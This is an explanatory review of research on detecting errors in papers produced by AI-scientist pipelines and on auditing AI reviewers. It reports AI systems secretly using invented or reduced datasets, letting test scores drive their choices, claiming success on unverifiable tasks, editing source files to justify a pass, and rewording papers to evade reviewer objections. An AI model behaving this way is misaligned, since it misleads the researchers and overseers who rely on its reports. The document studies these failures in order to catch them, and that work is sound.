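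The second is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training. The team mislabeled 20% or 30% of the test data, so a method without leakage could score at most about 80% or 70%. Neither system trained on the test data, but The AI Scientist used a reduced or invented dataset in five of 20 runs, with reported accuracies between 97% and 100% in four of them. Agent Laboratory did the same in two of 20 runs, and neither of the resulting papers disclosed it.

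To test for misused metrics, the team defined two equally valid measures and designed the test data to make one look worse. They found no evidence that either system deliberately chose the measure that looked better, but the choices were arbitrary. When one of the measures came first in the instructions, Agent Laboratory reported only that measure in all 20 runs. The AI Scientist used neither measure in 16 of 40 runs.

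Both systems showed the fourth failure, reporting only favourable results. In both, the judge that chooses among experiments has access to the test scores. The team gave each judge five attempts to choose from, then reversed the test scores so that the attempt with the best training and validation results had the worst test score.

| Attempt the judge picked | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, reversed |
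|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1% | 10% | 0% | 49% |

Researchers are supposed to keep test scores out of such choices, because the highest test score is partly due to luck. The reversed scores were also suspicious. A method that does worst in training and best on the test should make a researcher look for a bug, yet The AI Scientist's judge chose it about half the time.

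### What the logs and code reveal

For each failure, Luo and colleagues then collected 200 projects, half of them with the failure, and asked Gemini 2.5 Flash to find it.

| Failure | Correct verdicts, paper only | Correct verdicts, paper, logs and code | Clean projects wrongly flagged, paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor benchmark choice | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80% | 22% |
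| Misused metrics | 49% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Only favourable results | 53.5% | 70% | 27% |

Some of this gain comes from how the team built the test. Leakage and misused metrics were rare or absent in the real projects, so the team inserted them by hand. For leakage, they describe changing the code and logs but not the paper. If so, the paper contained no sign of the error. Many real errors also leave no sign in the paper, including the repeated test questions in the workshop paper. But planted errors may be easier to spot in code than natural ones, and the auditor's instructions specified which failure to look for.

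False alarms would be a problem in practice. Overall, the auditor with full access caught 78% of the failures and wrongly flagged 30% of the clean projects. If one project in ten had a given failure, the auditor would flag about 35 of every 100 projects, and someone would have to check them all to find the roughly eight that had the failure.

A pipeline's developers can provide the files with almost no effort, since the software produces them anyway, but reading them takes more work. The *Nature*-family papers that Kim and colleagues studied came with a median of 18 code files, and one had 8,285. Logs are useful only if they record what happened. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks, although none could be verified. The program that runs the experiments should therefore write the log, not the model whose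 work is under review.

### Finding errors in the text

Many errors are visible in the paper itself, and newer models seem to be better at finding them. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduces SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 errors that the original authors have acknowledged and that each led to a correction or retraction. OpenAI's o3, the best of ten models, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were among these 91.

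A few months later, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got much better results from GPT-5 in *To Err Is Human*. Their checker first looks for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas or a table that contradicts the text, then removes false alarms in a second pass. The researchers checked 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263 (83%). They also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. Running it costs less than $0.50 per paper.

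In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors across ten psychology papers and tested 11 configurations of AI models and commercial review tools. The best, GPT-5.5, caught 71 errors at about $0.30 per paper, while the weakest, a commercial service, caught 30.

| Test | Best system | Errors to find | Found | Reports that were wrong or unlisted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | o3 | 91 real errors | 21% | 94% |
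| Bianchi and colleagues | GPT-5 checker | 90 planted errors | 60% | 17% |
| Litvak | GPT-5.5 | 100 planted errors | 71% | Not measured |

The rise from 21% to 71% probably exaggerates the progress, because planted errors may be easier to find than errors that got past authors and referees. Litvak had to make his first set harder because the models found nearly everything in it. The best evidence on real errors comes from *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), in which Gemini 3.1 Pro found more than half of 29 SPOT errors. But these were all errors in equations or proofs, and o3 had already found 63% of SPOT's errors of that kind when given four attempts.

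The false alarm figures are even harder to compare. SPOT counts any reported error that isn't on its list as a false alarm. Son and colleagues think it highly unlikely that models found real errors missing from the list. However, the GPT-5 checker reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per published paper, and people confirmed most of the ones they checked, so some of o3's apparent false alarms may have been real but minor mistakes.

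Minor mistakes are so common that asking whether a paper has any errors is nearly useless. *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) asked three models this question about articles in eight journals. One of them, GPT-OSS 120B, reported "clear errors" in 58% of the articles in one journal and 95% in another. A reviewer is more useful if it identifies where each error is and what it is likely to affect, so a person can check the serious ones first.

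Changing the instructions can also help and takes almost no effort. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), telling two models to verify the paper raised the share of errors they found from 12% to 22%. Giving the models the figures along with the text made them find fewer errors.

Every system Litvak tested missed the same seven of the errors he had introduced, and all seven were omissions. In one case, he had deleted a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions. Similarly, a paper from an AI scientist pipeline can look complete even if it leaves out the pipeline's failed attempts.

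### Running the experiments again

Another remedy is to have an agent run the code and compare its output with the paper. Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built such an agent in *The Story is Not the Science* for mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model's inner workings produce its behaviour. The agent reads the report and the code, repeats the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for other models or data. The team tried it on 30 projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people, and had a human expert assess each project with the same checklist the agent used.

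The experts found 87 failures. The agent found 67 of these and 51 that the experts had missed. One AI-written report gave a score of 0.66, but the agent got 0.72. The report didn't mention that the original code had used only the first 20 examples.

The agent's agreement with the experts was above 80%, but it averaged about 45% for versions that had only the report or could read the code but not run it. Luo and colleagues had found that reading the code helps a lot, but their auditor also had logs of completed runs and looked for one named failure at a time. This checklist covers whether the code works and gives the same results, which is hard to tell without running it.

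The experts were three of the study's authors, and only one of them assessed each project. The agent failed a project on a check if the project failed that check in any of three runs, which made the agent stricter. In early tests, it sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so the team restricted its access. The agent typically took under half an hour for an AI-written project and about an hour for a human-written one, while the experts averaged 2.2 hours.

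*Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026) describes a trial at the STAI-X 2026 conference. For 36 accepted papers, authors listed which results their code should reproduce, and an agent checked 133 tables and figures. It couldn't reproduce 85 of them, but it judged that 68 of these didn't call for changes from the authors. For example, the full experiment might take too long to run, or the data might be private. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something to clarify or fix.

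After human review, the organisers raised 20 issues with ten papers, including missing code, crashes and differences between code and paper. They eventually closed all 20, although some results remained only partly verified.

A failed rerun is weak evidence against a paper. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) reports that its agent failed to replicate several results that the researchers had good reason to trust. Dong and colleagues mention a project at ICML 2026 whose organisers called a paper's result incorrect and then withdrew the claim. Their rerun had compared running times in different units.

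A successful rerun has limits too. *From Prose to Properties* (2026) describes a system whose agents found two errors that the papers' authors confirmed, but it warns that a pass doesn't guarantee that a claim is correct. New data can expose flaws in the code that a rerun would only repeat, but finding that data is the hardest part to automate. *ReplicatorBench* (Rajtmajer, 2026) reports that agents replicating social science studies could run the experiments but struggled to find new data.

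Agents can also do the checking and leave the judgement to people. In *FactReview* (2026), reviewers who used a system that runs a paper's code found 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 on their own, and spent 74% less time. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences generate the text for reviewers from the executed code and bar authors from editing that text. This would stop a pipeline from raising its score by rewording the paper.

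### A separate reviewer for the final grade

A reviewer that guides revisions shouldn't also give the final grade. Each time it objects, the pipeline either fixes the problem or finds wording that avoids the objection. After several rounds, the remaining errors are mostly ones this reviewer misses, so its approval is weaker evidence than it would be for a paper it hadn't helped revise. In *AppliedScientist*, a held-out reviewer, which didn't guide the revisions, measured a little over half the gain that the guiding reviewer measured.

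A held-out reviewer doesn't stay held out for long if developers keep adjusting the pipeline after seeing its scores, because they are then selecting for those scores too, though more slowly.

A reviewer from a different model family helps only if it makes different mistakes, and there is some evidence that it does. Litvak found that running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, while pooling all the systems raised the total from 71 to 93. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), only 32% of the planted errors caught by at least one of the three models were caught by all three.

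The reviewers still miss the same errors more often than chance would predict. If GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the two commercial tools in Litvak's test missed errors independently, the chance that all five would miss a given one would be 0.29 × 0.40 × 0.58 × 0.43 × 0.70, or about 2%. That would leave about two of the 100 errors missed by all five, but there were at least seven.

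Giving the second reviewer the code may help more than choosing a model from a different company.

### An audit of 50 papers

To estimate a reviewer's false approval rate, the share of approved papers that are bad, people have to check a random sample of the papers it approved. Suppose a pipeline's reviewer has approved 500 papers. Experts examine 50 of them, chosen at random, along with their code, and find that 15 have an error serious enough for rejection. The estimated false approval rate is 15/50, or 30%.

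The standard error is √(0.30 × 0.70 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 13 points, so the range is 17% to 43%. The Wilson interval, which works better for small samples, is 19% to 44%. At those rates, the pipeline's 500 approved papers could include about 95 to 220 bad ones. Narrowing the margin to five points would require auditing about 320 papers. Even if the experts had found no bad papers among the 50, the true rate could still be as high as 6%.

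The audit should also cover rejected papers. Suppose the experts check 50 of those and find 35 bad ones:

| | Approved | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Bad papers in the sample of 50 | 15 | 35 | |
| Estimated bad papers | 150 | 1,050 | 1,200 |

We can now estimate that the reviewer approved 150 of the 1,200 bad papers, a false positive rate of 12.5%, and wrongly rejected about 450 of the 800 good ones. Its approval is still informative, because 30% of the approved papers are bad, compared with 60% of the whole pool. If the experts had found only 15 bad papers among the 50 rejected ones they checked, the reviewer's approval would have been worthless, even though the results for the approved papers would have been the same.

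Auditors shouldn't know which papers the reviewer approved, since that could influence them. They will also miss some errors. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the experts found 87 (63%) of the 138 failures that either they or the agent identified. If auditors recognised only 63% of bad papers and never judged a good one to be bad, the actual false approval rate in the example would be about 48% instead of 30%. At 2.2 hours per paper, checking all 100 papers would take 220 hours.

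### What to publish with a score

Few developers will pay for an audit of every batch, but they can publish enough for readers to judge a score:

1. How many papers the pipeline produced, how many it or its developers discarded, at which stage and for what reasons.
2. The reviewer's exact model, prompt and acceptance threshold, all fixed before it scores the papers.
3. The scores of all the papers, including the discarded ones.
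4. Scores from a held-out reviewer, with its error rates on papers of the same kind.

The first item shows how much selection went into the result. Yamada and colleagues published most of this information for their workshop submissions, but not the Automated Reviewer's scores for all 37 drafts.

Fixing the prompt and threshold in advance prevents developers from adjusting them until a favourite paper passes. The model version matters too, because newer models can apply different criteria. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Claude Opus 4.6 named honest reporting of limitations as a strength in 18% of its reviews, while Claude models from Opus 5 on did so in 50% to 67%. Litvak also gives the date of each run, since some providers update a model without changing its name and the commercial tools don't reveal their versions.

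The evidence so far suggests that admitting weaknesses won't lower a paper's score, though developers may worry that it will. *Same Papers, Different Verdicts* also tested deleting limitations and negative results from 21 papers. Compared with deleting background text of the same length, deleting these passages lowered the papers' average percentile by 1.1 points with the GPT models and 1.4 with Opus 5.5. Both differences could be due to chance.

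### Human reviewers also see only the paper

Developers could object that these demands hold AI-written papers to a higher standard than human ones. Conference referees also usually judge only the paper, and they miss serious errors. Bianchi and colleagues describe a paper accepted at ICLR 2020 in which one mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Bai and colleagues found missing or broken code in human-written projects too.

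This is a fair description of human review, but it makes human approval of an AI-written paper weaker evidence. If referees can't see errors in the code, their acceptance doesn't show that the code is right, whoever wrote it.

AI-written and human-written papers can carry different risks after passing the same review. Human researchers have usually worked with the code behind their paper, can answer questions about it, and risk their reputations if it is wrong. In an AI scientist pipeline, it's possible that nobody has looked at the code. The pipeline can also write hundreds of papers and keep the ones whose errors the reviewer missed, which few human teams could do.

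The objection is a better argument for checking all papers' code than for checking none. STAI-X checked the code of all its accepted papers and excluded any papers with unresolved issues from the proceedings.
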